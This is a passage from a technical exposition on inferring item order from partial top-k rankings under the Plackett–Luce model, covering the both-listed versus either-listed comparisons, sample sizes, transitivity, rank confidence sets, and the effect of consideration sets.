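If we also count the lists with D, A is ahead with probability 0.512 and B with probability 0.290, so A's share is 0.512/0.802, or 0.638.

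Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues prove the result by this pairing argument in their Lemma 4.5, but they state only one direction, that if $i$ is ahead of $j$ in more than half of the lists that name both, then $u_i > u_j$. They use the lemma to determine which of two items has the higher utility before comparing how often people consider each one. The lemma also holds when people overlook some of the items.

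The converse of the lemma also holds. Suppose $u_i > u_j$. Then $j can't be ahead in more than half of the lists, because the lemma would then give $u_j > u_i$. The pairing argument also rules out an exact tie, because the inequality is strict in every pair, so $i$ must be ahead in more than half. If two items differ in utility, enough lists will therefore show which one is higher.

The proof uses only one fact about the Plackett–Luce model, that a list is more probable with the higher-utility item ahead. It therefore also works for other models with the swap property, but if some twins are equally probable, the guarantee may weaken to "at least half".

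### Direction without size

Comparing two items only in the lists that name both is much less useful for judging how far apart their utilities are. A ranks above B with probability 2/3 in complete rankings, but with a lower probability in top-k lists that name both.

| Pair | Utility gap | Both listed, k = 2 | Both listed, k = 3 | Complete rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A above B | 0.693 | 0.600 | 0.638 | 0.667 |
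| B above C | 0.693 | 0.538 | 0.598 | 0.667 |
| A above C | 1.386 | 0.636 | 0.717 | 0.800 |

The gap between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C. In complete rankings, A is therefore ahead of B with the same probability that B is ahead of C, but in top-2 lists the two probabilities differ. Top-2 lists can even make a smaller gap look larger. If D's weight were 0.5 instead of 1, B would have four times the weight of D but would be ahead in only 56 percent of the top-2 lists that name both. A would have only twice the weight of B but would be ahead in 61 percent of the top-2 lists that name A and B.

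For $k = 2$ we can derive the share exactly. Let $W$ be the total weight of all the items. Only two lists name both $i$ and $j$, and their probabilities are

$$P(i, j) = \frac{w_i}{W} \cdot \frac{w_j}{W - w_i}, \qquad P(j, i) = \frac{w_j}{W} \cdot \frac{w_i}{W - w_j}.$$

The ratio of the first to the second is $(W - w_j)/(W - w_i)$, so

$$P(i \text{ above } j \mid \text{both listed}) = \frac{W - w_j}{2W - w_i - w_j}.$$

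For A and B this is 6/10. Subtracting one half leaves

$$\frac{w_i - w_j}{2(2W - w_i - w_j)},$$

which has the difference between the two weights on top and roughly four times the total weight underneath. The lead therefore depends on the other items as well as on $i$ and $j$, and it shrinks towards zero as the total weight grows.

The next table keeps A at weight 4 and B at weight 2 and adds more items of weight 1.

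| Number of items | Both listed, k = 2 | Both listed, k = 3 | Complete rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.638 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.563 | 0.667 |
| 50 | 0.510 | 0.513 | 0.667 |
| 500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | 0.667 |

With 500 items, A still has twice the weight of B, but the top-2 and top-3 lists that include both are almost evenly split between those that rank A above B and those that rank B above A. For top-2 lists, the split depends on the total weight of the items, not on how many there are. A thousand extra items with a combined weight of 0.01 would leave the share that ranks A first at 0.600.

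The shares shrink because we keep only the top-2 lists that name both A and B. A comes first twice as often as B. But when A comes first, B comes second with probability 2/4, and when B comes first, A comes second with probability 4/6. We therefore drop half of the lists that start with A but only a third of those that start with B, which cuts A's lead from 2 to 1 down to 1.5 to 1.

With fifty items, A is still twice as likely as B to come first. But B follows A with probability 2/50, while A follows B with probability 4/52, which is nearly twice as high. The lists that contain both items are therefore split almost evenly between the two orders.

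For longer lists, the race description is easier to use. Both $i$ and $j$ make a top-k list if they arrive before $k - 1$ of the other items have arrived. If the other items are numerous and none of them dominates, those $k - 1$ arrivals happen very early, long before $i$ or $j$ would usually arrive. An item that arrives within such a short interval is about equally likely to do so at any moment in it, so if both $i$ and $j$ arrive within it, either order is about equally likely. The heavier item is much more likely to arrive in the interval, but we lose that information when we look only at cases where both do.

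### Counting lists that name only one item

The *either-listed comparison* keeps every list that names at least one of the two items, and counts a listed item as above an unlisted one. In effect, each of these lists shows which of the two items the person picked first.

Consider any pick at which both items are still available. The person picks $i$ with probability $w_i / D_s$ and $j$ with probability $w_j / D_s$, where $D_s$ is the remaining weight. If we know that the person picked one of these two, the probability that it was $i$ is

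$$\frac{w_i / D_s}{w_i / D_s + w_j / D_s} = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

The remaining weight cancels, so it makes no difference how many picks came before or which items have gone. Since the probability is the same at every pick, it is also the same for the list as a whole:

$$P(i \text{ above } j \mid \text{at least one listed}) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which also gives the probability that one item ranks above the other in a complete ranking. If people consider all the items, the either-listed share for A and B is 0.667 for every $k$. When $k = 1$, no list can name both, but A comes first with probability 4/8 and B with probability 2/8, so the share is still 4/6.

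Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, use this fact in a setting where the available items change from choice to choice. They study algorithms that try to find the best item by repeatedly offering someone a set of items and observing the choice. An algorithm may use earlier choices to select the next set. To show that this does not distort the comparison between $i$ and $j$, they simulate each choice from a set containing both items with two coins. The first coin determines whether the choice is one of these two items. If it is, the second coin selects $i$ with probability $w_i/(w_i + w_j)$ and $j$ otherwise. Only the first coin's probability depends on the other items in the set. The same reasoning applies to a top-k list, where a person's earlier picks determine which items remain.

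We can show both comparisons together using 84 hypothetical top-2 lists, distributed in exact proportion to their probabilities in the example. Three of them name neither A nor B, and the other 81 divide as follows.

| The list names | A above B | B above A | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 21 | 14 | 0.600 |
| Only one | 33 | 13 | 0.717 |
| At least one | 54 | 27 | 0.667 |

Counting only the lists that include both A and B understates A's advantage, and counting only the lists that include just one of them overstates it. Counting both kinds of list gives exactly 2 to 1.

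This always happens when lists have at least two places and leave at least one item off. Let $i$ have the higher utility. Replacing $i$ on a list with an unlisted $j$ divides the list's probability by at least $w_i/w_j$, and by more if other picks follow. So among lists that include only one of the two, the odds in favour of $i$ are higher than $w_i/w_j$. The overall odds equal $w_i/w_j$, so the odds among lists that include both must be lower.

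### What the discarded lists contain

When lists are short and there are many items, the both-listed comparison discards nearly all the relevant lists. In the earlier example, one US state has a weight of 2 and the other forty-nine each have a weight of 1. Suppose we compare the heavy state with one of the others. In 10,000 top-3 lists, we would expect about 47 to name both, with the heavy state ahead in about 24 and the other state ahead in about 23. But about 1,106 lists would name only the heavy state, and about 542 only the other one.

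The evidence that one state has twice the weight of the other is in the roughly 1,650 lists that name only one of them. A researcher who sees only the 47 lists has almost no sign of this difference.

Counting the comparisons in each list also measures the loss. The first state on a top-3 list is above 49 others, the second is above 48 and the third is above 47, which makes 144 comparisons. Only 3 of these are between two listed states. Saha and Gopalan (2019), in *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model*, extract all the comparisons from a list in this way, a method called *rank breaking*. Their algorithm compares each item with a reference item that is probably close to the best, and drops the item if its share of wins falls too far below one half.

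Leaving out some of the comparisons also biases estimates of the utilities. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes a theorem by Azari Soufiani and colleagues on which comparisons avoid this bias. A researcher who compares a listed item with any item below it has to compare it with every item below it, including the unlisted ones. Otherwise the estimated utilities can stay wrong however many rankings there are. Comparing two items only when both are listed breaks this rule, though it still correctly identifies which item has the higher utility.

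Economists use the either-listed way of counting in more general models too. Yan and Yoo (2019), in *Semiparametric Estimation of the Random Utility Model with Rank-Ordered Choice Data*, treat all unlisted items as tied just below the last listed one. They assume that one item has a higher utility than another exactly when people rank it above the other more often than below. In the Plackett–Luce model, this follows from the formula above.

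In other random utility models, whether the assumption holds depends on the noise. For complete rankings, Yan and Yoo show that it holds if, for every pair of items, the difference between the two noise terms has a median of zero and a strictly increasing distribution function. Some items' scores can therefore be noisier than others', and the noise can be correlated across items. For shorter lists, a median of zero is not enough, because whether an item makes the list depends on its noise relative to every other item's, not just that of the item we are comparing it with.

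The either-listed comparison can be wrong when people overlook an item. The both-listed comparison avoids this problem because a person who lists two items must have thought of both.

### Why the true directions cannot form a cycle

With three or more items, pairwise comparisons could in principle contradict one another. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. A third of people rank X > Y > Z, a third rank Y > Z > X, and a third rank Z > X > Y. Two thirds then prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. No utilities could match all three majorities, because X's utility would have to be higher than itself.

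If all the rankings come from one Plackett–Luce model, the true probabilities can't form such a cycle. Suppose that $i$ is above $j$ more than half the time, and $j$ is above $l$ more than half the time. Then $u_i > u_j$ and $u_j > u_l$, so $u_i > u_l$, and $i$ must be above $l$ more than half the time. This holds for both comparisons at every list length where they are defined. The groups in the Condorcet paradox could each follow a Plackett–Luce model, but they would need different utilities.

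Majorities in a small sample can still form a cycle. If three people each rank A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, the majorities form a cycle about 2.5 percent of the time. With more items, there are more triples that can form one. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of items grows, provided the number of people is fixed at three or more and the weights stay between two fixed bounds. So a cycle among the majorities of a few people who have ranked many items is no evidence against the Plackett–Luce model.

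The true probabilities also satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity*, a stronger condition than the absence of cycles. Psychologists distinguish several forms of stochastic transitivity, all conditions on the probabilities for three items. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that $i$ is above $j$, and suppose that $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jl}$ are both at least one half. The *weak* form requires $p_{il}$ to be at least one half too. The *strong* form requires $p_{il}$ to be at least as large as the larger of $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jl}$.

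The Plackett–Luce model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity over complete rankings because odds multiply along a chain, and when two odds are both at least 1, their product is at least as large as either. The either-listed comparison has the same probabilities, so it also satisfies the condition. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives an equivalent condition, that if $i$ is better than $j$, then $i$ has at least as good a chance as $j$ against any third item.

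Strong stochastic transitivity matters to anyone who sorts items by a single score, such as their average share of wins. Suppose X beats Y 51 percent of the time, Y beats Z 99 percent, and X beats Z 51 percent. Weak transitivity holds, and X wins a majority against both of the others. But X's average share is 0.51 and Y's is 0.74, so sorting by averages would put Y first. This can't happen under strong transitivity, because the better item does at least as well against every opponent. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) finds that the merit scores in its own model also put the items in the right order under strong transitivity, but not always under the weak form.

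Strong transitivity also lets a researcher leave close pairs undecided without creating contradictions among the rest. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (Cheng and Hüllermeier, 2011) keeps a pairwise preference only if its probability is above some threshold. The paper proves that if the probabilities come from a Plackett–Luce model, any threshold of at least one half gives a consistent partial order. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 keeps only "A above C" and "A above D", while a threshold of 0.6 puts A above B and both of them above C and D. An earlier method took its probabilities from the votes of many separate models, and the preferences it kept could form a cycle when the threshold was low.

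Pairwise probabilities can satisfy strong transitivity and still measure utility gaps incorrectly. In top-2 lists that name both items, the odds of $i$ over $j$ are $(W - w_j)/(W - w_i)$. These are exactly the odds of a Bradley–Terry model in which each item has weight $1/(W - w_i)$ instead of $w_i$. A Bradley–Terry model of these comparisons would therefore fit perfectly and put the items in the right order, but it would estimate the gap between A and B as 0.405 when the true gap is 0.693.

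## How many rankings are needed to order two items

The item with the lower utility can come out ahead by chance. This risk depends on how many lists allow a comparison of the two items and on how far the true probability that one ranks above the other is from one half.

### The chance of a wrong majority

Suppose A has the higher utility, and let $p = \tfrac12 + g$ be the probability that A is ahead of B in a usable comparison. We call $g$ the *lead*. For $n$ independent comparisons, *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that A fails to win a majority:

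$$P(\text{A is ahead in at most half of them}) \le e^{-2ng^2}.$$

To prove this, let $q = 1 - p$, and let $X$ be a product with a factor of $\sqrt{q/p}$ for each comparison in which A is ahead and $\sqrt{p/q}$ for each in which B is ahead. If B is ahead at least as often as A, then $X \ge 1$. Each factor averages $2\sqrt{pq}$, so the expected value of $X$ is $(2\sqrt{pq})^n$. A positive random quantity is at least 1 with probability no greater than its expected value, so B is ahead at least as often as A with probability at most $(2\sqrt{pq})^n$. The bound follows because $2\sqrt{pq} = \sqrt{1 - 4g^2} \le e^{-2g^2}$.

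A researcher usually chooses the number of lists, not the number of comparisons. If a list is usable with probability $s$, we can extend the proof by letting an unusable list multiply the product by 1. With $N$ lists, the chance of failure is then at most $e^{-2Nsg^2}$, so to keep it below $\delta$ it is enough to collect

$$N = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,s\,g^2}$$

lists. Halving the usable share doubles this number, and halving the lead quadruples it. In complete rankings every list is usable, and for a 5 percent risk the formula gives 29 rankings if the utilities differ by 1, and 2,401 if they differ by 0.1.

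The lists must be independent, which is reasonable if different people make them. But in some studies, an algorithm uses earlier answers to decide which items to offer next, so the number of usable comparisons can depend on their results. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, prove a version of the bound for this case. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that there are at least $v$ usable comparisons and that A's share of them is too low by $\eta$ or more is at most $e^{-2v\eta^2}$.

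Hoeffding's bound is cautious. If A is ahead with probability 2/3, the bound for 21 comparisons is 31 percent, but the exact chance of a wrong majority is 5.6 percent. For a more realistic estimate, we can ask how many comparisons make the lead equal to 1.645 standard errors, which corresponds to a risk of about 5 percent under a normal approximation. The standard error of A's share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so

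$$n = 1.645^2 \times \frac{p(1-p)}{g^2}.$$

For $p = 2/3$ this gives 21.6 comparisons.

### Two items among ninety-six

Suppose A has weight 4, B has weight 2, and 94 other items each have weight 1, for a total weight of 100. Each person gives a top-2 list. The table shows how many lists we need with the both-listed comparison, which uses only lists naming both items, and with the either-listed comparison, which uses lists naming at least one.

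| | Both-listed | Either-listed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable share, $s$ | 4/100 × 2/96 + 2/100 × 4/98 = 0.00165 | 1 − 94/100 × 93/99 = 0.117 |
| A is ahead, $p$ | 98/194 = 0.505 | 4/6 = 0.667 |
| Lead, $g$ | 1/194 | 1/6 |
| Comparisons, $n$ | 25,458 | 21.6 |
| Lists, $n/s$ | 15.4 million | 185 |

The both-listed comparison requires more than 80,000 times as many lists because only 0.165 percent of lists name both items, and each item ranks higher in about half of those. Using Hoeffding's bound instead of the normal approximation raises the required number of lists to about 34 million for the both-listed comparison and 461 for the other.

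Adding more items of weight 1 makes the difference larger.

| Items | Total weight | Lists, both-listed | Lists, either-listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 156 | 22 |
| 16 | 20 | 16,500 | 42 |
| 96 | 100 | 15.4 million | 185 |
| 196 | 200 | 259 million | 365 |

When the total weight $W$ is large, doubling it roughly halves the both-listed lead, which quadruples the number of comparisons needed. It also cuts the share of lists that include both items to about a quarter, so the number of lists needed grows roughly as $W^4$. For the either-listed comparison, the lead stays at 1/6 and only the share of usable lists falls, so the number of lists needed grows roughly in proportion to $W$.

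Longer lists reduce the number of lists needed, particularly for the both-listed comparison. If each person in the 96-item example names three items instead of two, the requirements fall to about 2.9 million and 127 lists.

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues warn that inferences from their lemma about lists naming both items are prone to sampling noise when items are rare. In their analysis of the state-history survey, they instead took the order of the utilities from a question that gave people a fixed set of states.

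### Ordering all the items

No realistic amount of data will reliably separate two items with almost equal utilities, so to order many items we need to decide which mistakes matter. Alovisetti and colleagues call a ranking *ε-accurate* if every pair it puts in the wrong order has a utility gap smaller than $\varepsilon$. They ask how many observations an algorithm needs to produce such a ranking with probability at least $1 - \delta$, assuming log-concave noise with a variance of at most $V$.

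With complete rankings, the number needed is of order $V/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. This follows from Alovisetti and colleagues' lower limit on the lead. If two utilities differ by $\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ is not too large compared with the noise, the lead is at least $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{6V})$. Putting this into Hoeffding's bound gives $12V\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ rankings for one pair. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $V/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Their proof uses Gumbel noise and a utility gap of exactly $\varepsilon$, so the Plackett–Luce model is one of the hard cases.

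If people name only their first choice, the number of rankings needed rises to order $V/(P_{\min}\varepsilon^2)$, where $P_{\min}$ is the probability that the least popular item comes first. Again, there is a matching lower bound. A first choice helps to order two items only if it is one of them, so the least popular items produce the fewest usable observations. In the 96-item example, $P_{\min}$ is 0.01, so this order is a hundred times higher than for complete rankings.

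Saha and Gopalan's rate for first choices has no such factor. For $M$ items, their algorithms need on the order of $(M/\varepsilon^2)\ln(M/\delta)$ answers, but $\varepsilon$ has a different meaning. They scale the weights so that the largest is 1, and allow a wrong order whenever two weights differ by less than $\varepsilon$. For example, two unpopular items with weights 0.02 and 0.01 differ in utility by 0.693, as much as A and B do, but either order is acceptable when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Alovisetti and colleagues attribute the difference between the rates to this more lenient criterion.

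Alovisetti and colleagues always offer every item, whereas Saha and Gopalan's algorithms choose which items to offer. A researcher who can choose may offer two unpopular items on their own, so that every answer compares them. $P_{\min}$ therefore limits learning from a fixed pool, but need not do so when the researcher can choose smaller sets.

Saha and Gopalan also show that offering larger sets doesn't improve the worst-case rate if people name only a winner. If people rank their top $k$ items from the set, the number of answers needed falls by a factor of $k$. Their algorithm again uses a reference item, which it offers with each group of other items. They prove that no algorithm that treats all item labels alike can improve on the order of this rate.

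Finding only the best item has a similar cost. Saha and Gopalan prove that an algorithm needs at least order $(M/(k\varepsilon^2))\ln(1/\delta)$ top-k lists to find an item whose weight is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. To find the exact best item, with weight $w_1$, they show that each rival with weight $w_a$ adds a term of order

$$\frac{w_1 w_a}{k\,(w_1 - w_a)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

to the minimum. The fraction $w_1w_a/(w_1 - w_a)^2$ equals $p(1-p)/(4g^2)$ for the best item against that rival in a complete ranking. Apart from the constant, this is the same ratio that determined how many comparisons we needed for A and B.

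Alovisetti and colleagues leave top-k lists from a fixed pool as an open problem. Under the Plackett–Luce model, we can still calculate a sufficient number of lists by putting the smallest usable share of any pair and the lead for a utility gap of $\varepsilon$ into the either-listed bound. Another method might need fewer lists.

### When the researcher assigns the items

A researcher can give each person a small set of items to rank in full instead of asking for a top-k list from a large pool. In *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) measure the size of such a study by the number of item assignments. For example, 1,000 people ranking 10 items each makes 10,000 assignments.

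Hajek and colleagues show that, for $M$ items whose utilities lie in a fixed range, making the average squared error in the utilities small requires at least order $M$ assignments. Order $M \log M$ assignments are enough if the researcher chooses each person's set at random. This is still true if we break each ranking into pairwise comparisons, using either every pair in the assigned set or only pairs that share no items. Using every pair is safe here because the researcher chose the set before the person ranked it.

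Hajek and colleagues also used simulations with 1,024 items to test how set size affects the error. With the total number of assignments held constant, replacing complete rankings with sets of two multiplied the squared error by about 4 when all utilities were equal and by about 6 when they ranged from −2 to 2. These errors are averages over all items, so a particular pair with similar utilities could still be in the wrong order.

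To select only the best few items, we don't need to order the items within that group. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting*, study a method that adds up each item's scores across rankings of small sets. They find that its success depends on the gap in expected score between the weakest item that belongs in the group and the strongest that does not. If the gap is above one threshold, the selection becomes reliable as the problem grows, but if it is below a second threshold, the probability of failure does not shrink.

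### Cycles in the sample

The true majorities under a single Plackett–Luce model can't form a cycle, so a cycle in a sample means that at least one of the sample's majorities is wrong or that two of the items have equal utilities.

When the utilities all differ, the chance of a cycle is at most the sum of the chances of error for the individual pairs. For A, B and C with weights 4, 2 and 1, Hoeffding's bound on the chance of error with 100 complete rankings is 0.0039 for A against B and for B against C, and far smaller for A against C. The chance of a cycle is thus below 0.8 percent. But if three items have equal utilities, the chance of a cycle among their majorities approaches about 8.8 percent as the number of complete rankings grows.

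A cycle shows that at least one comparison is wrong, but not which one. The absence of a cycle doesn't prove that the order is right, since the sample could reverse A and B and still give a consistent ranking.

Alovisetti and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving close pairs undecided. Their algorithm for complete rankings collects data until its estimates for all pairs are precise enough, then draws an arrow from one item to another only if the first item's share of wins against the second exceeds one half by a set margin. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every arrow points from higher to lower utility, so the arrows form no cycle and the algorithm can output any ranking that agrees with them. If a cycle does appear, at least one confidence interval has missed the true value, and the algorithm returns an arbitrary ranking.

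### Testing many pairs at once

Ninety-six items form 4,560 pairs. If each majority had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, we would expect 228 errors. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted risk by the number of pairs. The number of comparisons in Hoeffding's formula depends on the logarithm of the risk, so guaranteeing all 4,560 pairs at once takes only 3.8 times as many comparisons per pair as guaranteeing one, if the leads are the same.

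A researcher who checks the results after every new ranking, and stops once they look clear, has many chances to stop with the wrong order. Alovisetti and colleagues therefore divide the allowed risk of error among the checks as well as among the pairs. The $n$-th check gets a share proportional to $1/n^2$, so the total risk stays below $\delta$ however long the study runs.

Comparisons of different pairs come from the same lists, so their errors are correlated. The Bonferroni correction is still valid, but it can make the intervals wider than necessary. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which ranks language models, instead estimates these correlations and uses them to calculate how large the biggest standardised error among all pairs is likely to be.

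### From pairs to confidence sets for ranks

Confidence intervals that hold for all pairs together limit the ranks each item could have. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls a pair *resolved* if its interval for the utility difference excludes zero. An interval for the win share must instead exclude one half. If the intervals place $a$ items above a given item and $b$ items below it, its rank is between $1 + a$ and $M - b$.

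This example uses 168 top-2 lists from the running example with four items, distributed in exact proportion to their probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction gives intervals of $\pm\sqrt{2.74/n}$ around each share, for 95 percent confidence over all six pairs. D has the same weight as C, so its results against A and B are the same as C's.

| Pair | Either-listed wins | Interval | Both-listed wins | Interval |
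|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 108 to 54 | 0.54 to 0.80 | 42 to 28 | 0.40 to 0.80 |
| A against C | 124 to 31 | 0.67 to 0.93 | 21 to 12 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| B against C | 90 to 45 | 0.52 to 0.81 | 7 to 6 | 0.08 to 1.00 |
| C against D | 49 to 49 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 3 to 3 | 0 to 1 |

The either-listed comparison resolves every pair except C and D. It ranks A first and B second, and C and D could each rank third or fourth. The both-listed comparison resolves no pairs from the same 168 lists, so every item could have any rank from 1 to 4.

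A researcher interested in only one item can use narrower intervals, since they have to hold simultaneously only for the pairs that include this item. With 96 items, that is 95 pairs instead of 4,560, which makes the Hoeffding intervals about a sixth narrower. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also treats one-sided questions. For example, we can show that an item is outside the top ten by showing that at least ten others are above it, which requires only lower bounds on how far those items are ahead.

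Many methods for ranks rely on approximations that improve as the sample grows. Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, note that the central limit theorem does not apply to estimated ranks, because ranks are whole numbers and can jump when two scores are close. Their method instead simulates the random noise behind the data to find a region that contains it with, say, 95 percent probability, and keeps every ranking that could have produced the observed data with noise from that region. If the model is right and the region is exact, the resulting set contains the true ranking with at least 95 percent probability at any sample size. Checking every possible ranking soon becomes impractical as the number of items grows, so they also offer a faster version that discards rankings too different from the estimated one, which slightly lowers coverage. The approach extends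 to partial rankings under the Plackett–Luce model.

All these confidence sets for a single ranking assume that there is one true order. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, let utilities differ between people and derive confidence statements both for individual rankings and for the group's average. Each person compares only a small fraction of the items, so the method has to use information from other people. It does this by assuming that a few hidden features of the items account for most of the differences in taste.

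## Rankings made from only some of the items

The either-listed comparison treats every unlisted item as ranked below every listed one. But someone who leaves Ohio off a list of states may have forgotten it, in which case the list gives no information about how Ohio compares with the listed states. A person's *consideration set* is the set of items they have in mind when making a ranking.

### Forgotten or rejected

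Forgetting can have a large effect on what people choose. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-constrained valuation*, asked 2,811 people to choose an item from a category such as fast-food chains, fruit or running shoes. Some chose from a menu of 12 to 14 items, and others typed an answer without one. According to Neuroscience News' *How Imperfect Memory Causes Poor Choices*, 30 percent of people without a menu chose McDonald's, compared with 15 percent of those with one.

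McDonald's, apples and salmon were all chosen less often with a menu than without one, which preferences alone can't explain. If people without a menu could think of every option, a menu would only remove options. People whose favourite was missing would switch to something on the menu, and no item on it would be chosen less often. A third group of 256 people named as many items in each category as they could within a time limit. The items chosen less often with a menu were generally easier for this group to recall.

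To choose a brand from memory, a person must recall it and not recall any brand they like better. People recalled Adidas nearly as often as Nike, but only Nike did much better without a menu, because people who thought of Adidas usually thought of Nike too and preferred it. *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets* (Nedungadi, 1990) had already made this point after two experiments that changed how easily people recalled certain brands.

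### Adding a consideration step

Aoki-Sherwood and colleagues extend the Plackett–Luce model to allow for people overlooking some items. Each person considers item $i$ with *consideration probability* $p_i$, where $0 < p_i \le 1$, independently of the other items, then makes a top-k list from the considered items according to Plackett–Luce. Someone who considers fewer than $k$ items can't complete a list, so the model either excludes that person from the data or redraws the set of items they consider. An earlier version of the paper, *Bounding Consideration Probabilities in Consider-Then-Choose Ranking Models* (2024), calls this model "Plackett–Luce with consideration".

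The probability that a person considers exactly the set $S$, which must contain at least $k$ items, is

$$P(S) = \frac{1}{z} \prod_{i \in S} p_i \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - p_j),$$

where $z$ is the probability of considering at least $k$ items. To get the probability of a list, we average over all the sets that could have produced it:

$$P(r_1, \dots, r_k) = \sum_{S} P(S) \, P(r_1, \dots, r_k \mid S).$$

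The last factor is the Plackett–Luce product, where the remaining weight $D_s$ includes only items in $S$. This factor is zero if the list contains an item outside $S$.

In the earlier example of four items with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, suppose that people consider A 20 percent of the time, B 90 percent, and C and D always. There are then four possible consideration sets.

| Considered | Probability | A makes a top-2 list | B makes a top-2 list |
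|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.810 | 0.571 |
| A, C, D | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.933 | 0 |
| B, C, D | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 | 0.833 |
| C, D | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, B appears on 70 percent of the lists and A on only 16 percent, although A has twice the weight.

### Why the both-listed comparison still works

Only people who considered both A and B can list both. In the example, these people considered all four items, so their lists have the same probabilities as before. A is therefore still ahead of B in 60 percent of the lists that name both, although such lists are rarer because some people overlook A.

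With more items, people who list both $i$ and $j$ may have considered different sets of other items. For each set $S$ of items considered, a list is still more probable with the higher-utility item ahead than with the two swapped. Swapping two listed items does not change which sets could have produced the list, so both lists have the same factor $P(S)$ for each set, and adding over the sets preserves the inequality. As long as people sometimes list both items, the higher-utility item is ahead in more than half of the lists that contain both.

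This argument holds even if people don't consider items independently of one another. In Zhang and colleagues' model, for example, people search their memory by moving from one item to an associated one, so thinking of Burger King may bring Wendy's to mind. If people then ranked the items they recalled according to the Plackett–Luce model, the both-listed comparison would still identify the item with the higher utility.

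Consideration can also depend on the items' fixed utilities. Zhang and colleagues found that the items people valued more tended to be easier to recall, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.84 depending on the category. This does not affect the argument, because $P(S)$ can be any probability distribution over sets.

The size of A's majority over B depends on which items people consider. If everyone who considers A and B overlooks D, the total weight falls from 8 to 7, and among top-2 lists that name both A and B, the share that rank A first rises from 0.600 to 0.625.

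### When consideration depends on personal taste

The both-listed comparison can fail if consideration depends on the random part of a person's utility. Suppose the items are restaurants, and everyone considers A, C and D, but B is so obscure that people think of it only when it is their favourite. Then B is ahead of A in every list that names both, even though A has twice B's weight. Most people prefer A to B, but none of them think of B, so none of their lists name both.

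A link between taste and consideration is harmless if people overlook only items that would have missed their lists anyway, because they produce the same lists as if they had considered everything. The link can be a problem if people overlook an item that would have made the list, and do so more often when it would have ranked low than when it would have ranked high.

Economists have studied the same problem for single choices. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls dependence between preferences and choice sets especially relevant, because a person's unobserved characteristics can affect both what they like and which options they notice. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) allows for this dependence, but as a result the data only narrow down the possible distributions of preferences instead of determining one.

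A similar difficulty arises when someone else decides which options are available, as when a shop stocks what its customers like. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) distinguishes the choices researchers observe in such cases from the choice probabilities they want to know, which are the ones that would hold without this selection.

Zhang and colleagues measured recall, choices from a menu and choices without a menu in separate groups, so their data can't directly show whether people are more likely to recall items they like unusually well. Their model assumes that recall and personal taste are unrelated. It still explained an average of 94 percent of the variation in choices without a menu, compared with 69 percent for preferences alone and 53 percent for recall alone. This suggests that the assumption is a reasonable approximation for these goods, at least for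 predicting each item's overall share of choices.

### How the either-listed comparison can reverse

In the example, the either-listed comparison favours the wrong item. Out of 1,000 top-2 lists, we would expect about 134 to put A above B and 658 to put B above A, which gives B a share of 83 percent. But 600 of those 658 lists come from people who never considered A.

Collecting more lists brings the observed share closer to 83 percent, so a researcher who relies on this comparison becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

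The next table keeps the other consideration probabilities the same and varies A's.

| How often people consider A | A's share, both-listed | A's share, either-listed | Lists naming both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.600 | 0.170 | 7.5% |
| 40% | 0.600 | 0.322 | 15.0% |
| 60% | 0.600 | 0.460 | 22.5% |
| 80% | 0.600 | 0.585 | 30.0% |
| 100% | 0.600 | 0.699 | 37.5% |

The either-listed comparison wrongly favors B when people consider A less than about 66 percent of the time. When people always consider A but sometimes overlook B, the comparison overstates A's advantage, giving 0.699 instead of the 0.667 that the weights imply.

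If people consider items independently, a reversal is possible only when they consider the lower-utility item more often. Suppose A has the higher utility and people consider it at least as often as B. Among people who consider both items, more pick A first. Among people who consider only one of them, those who consider A are at least as numerous as those who consider B, and are more likely to list their item because A has the greater weight. The comparison therefore favours A in both groups.

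Even when people consider A and B equally often, the size of A's lead can still be distorted. If they consider each item half the time, A's either-listed share is 0.577, well below 0.667.

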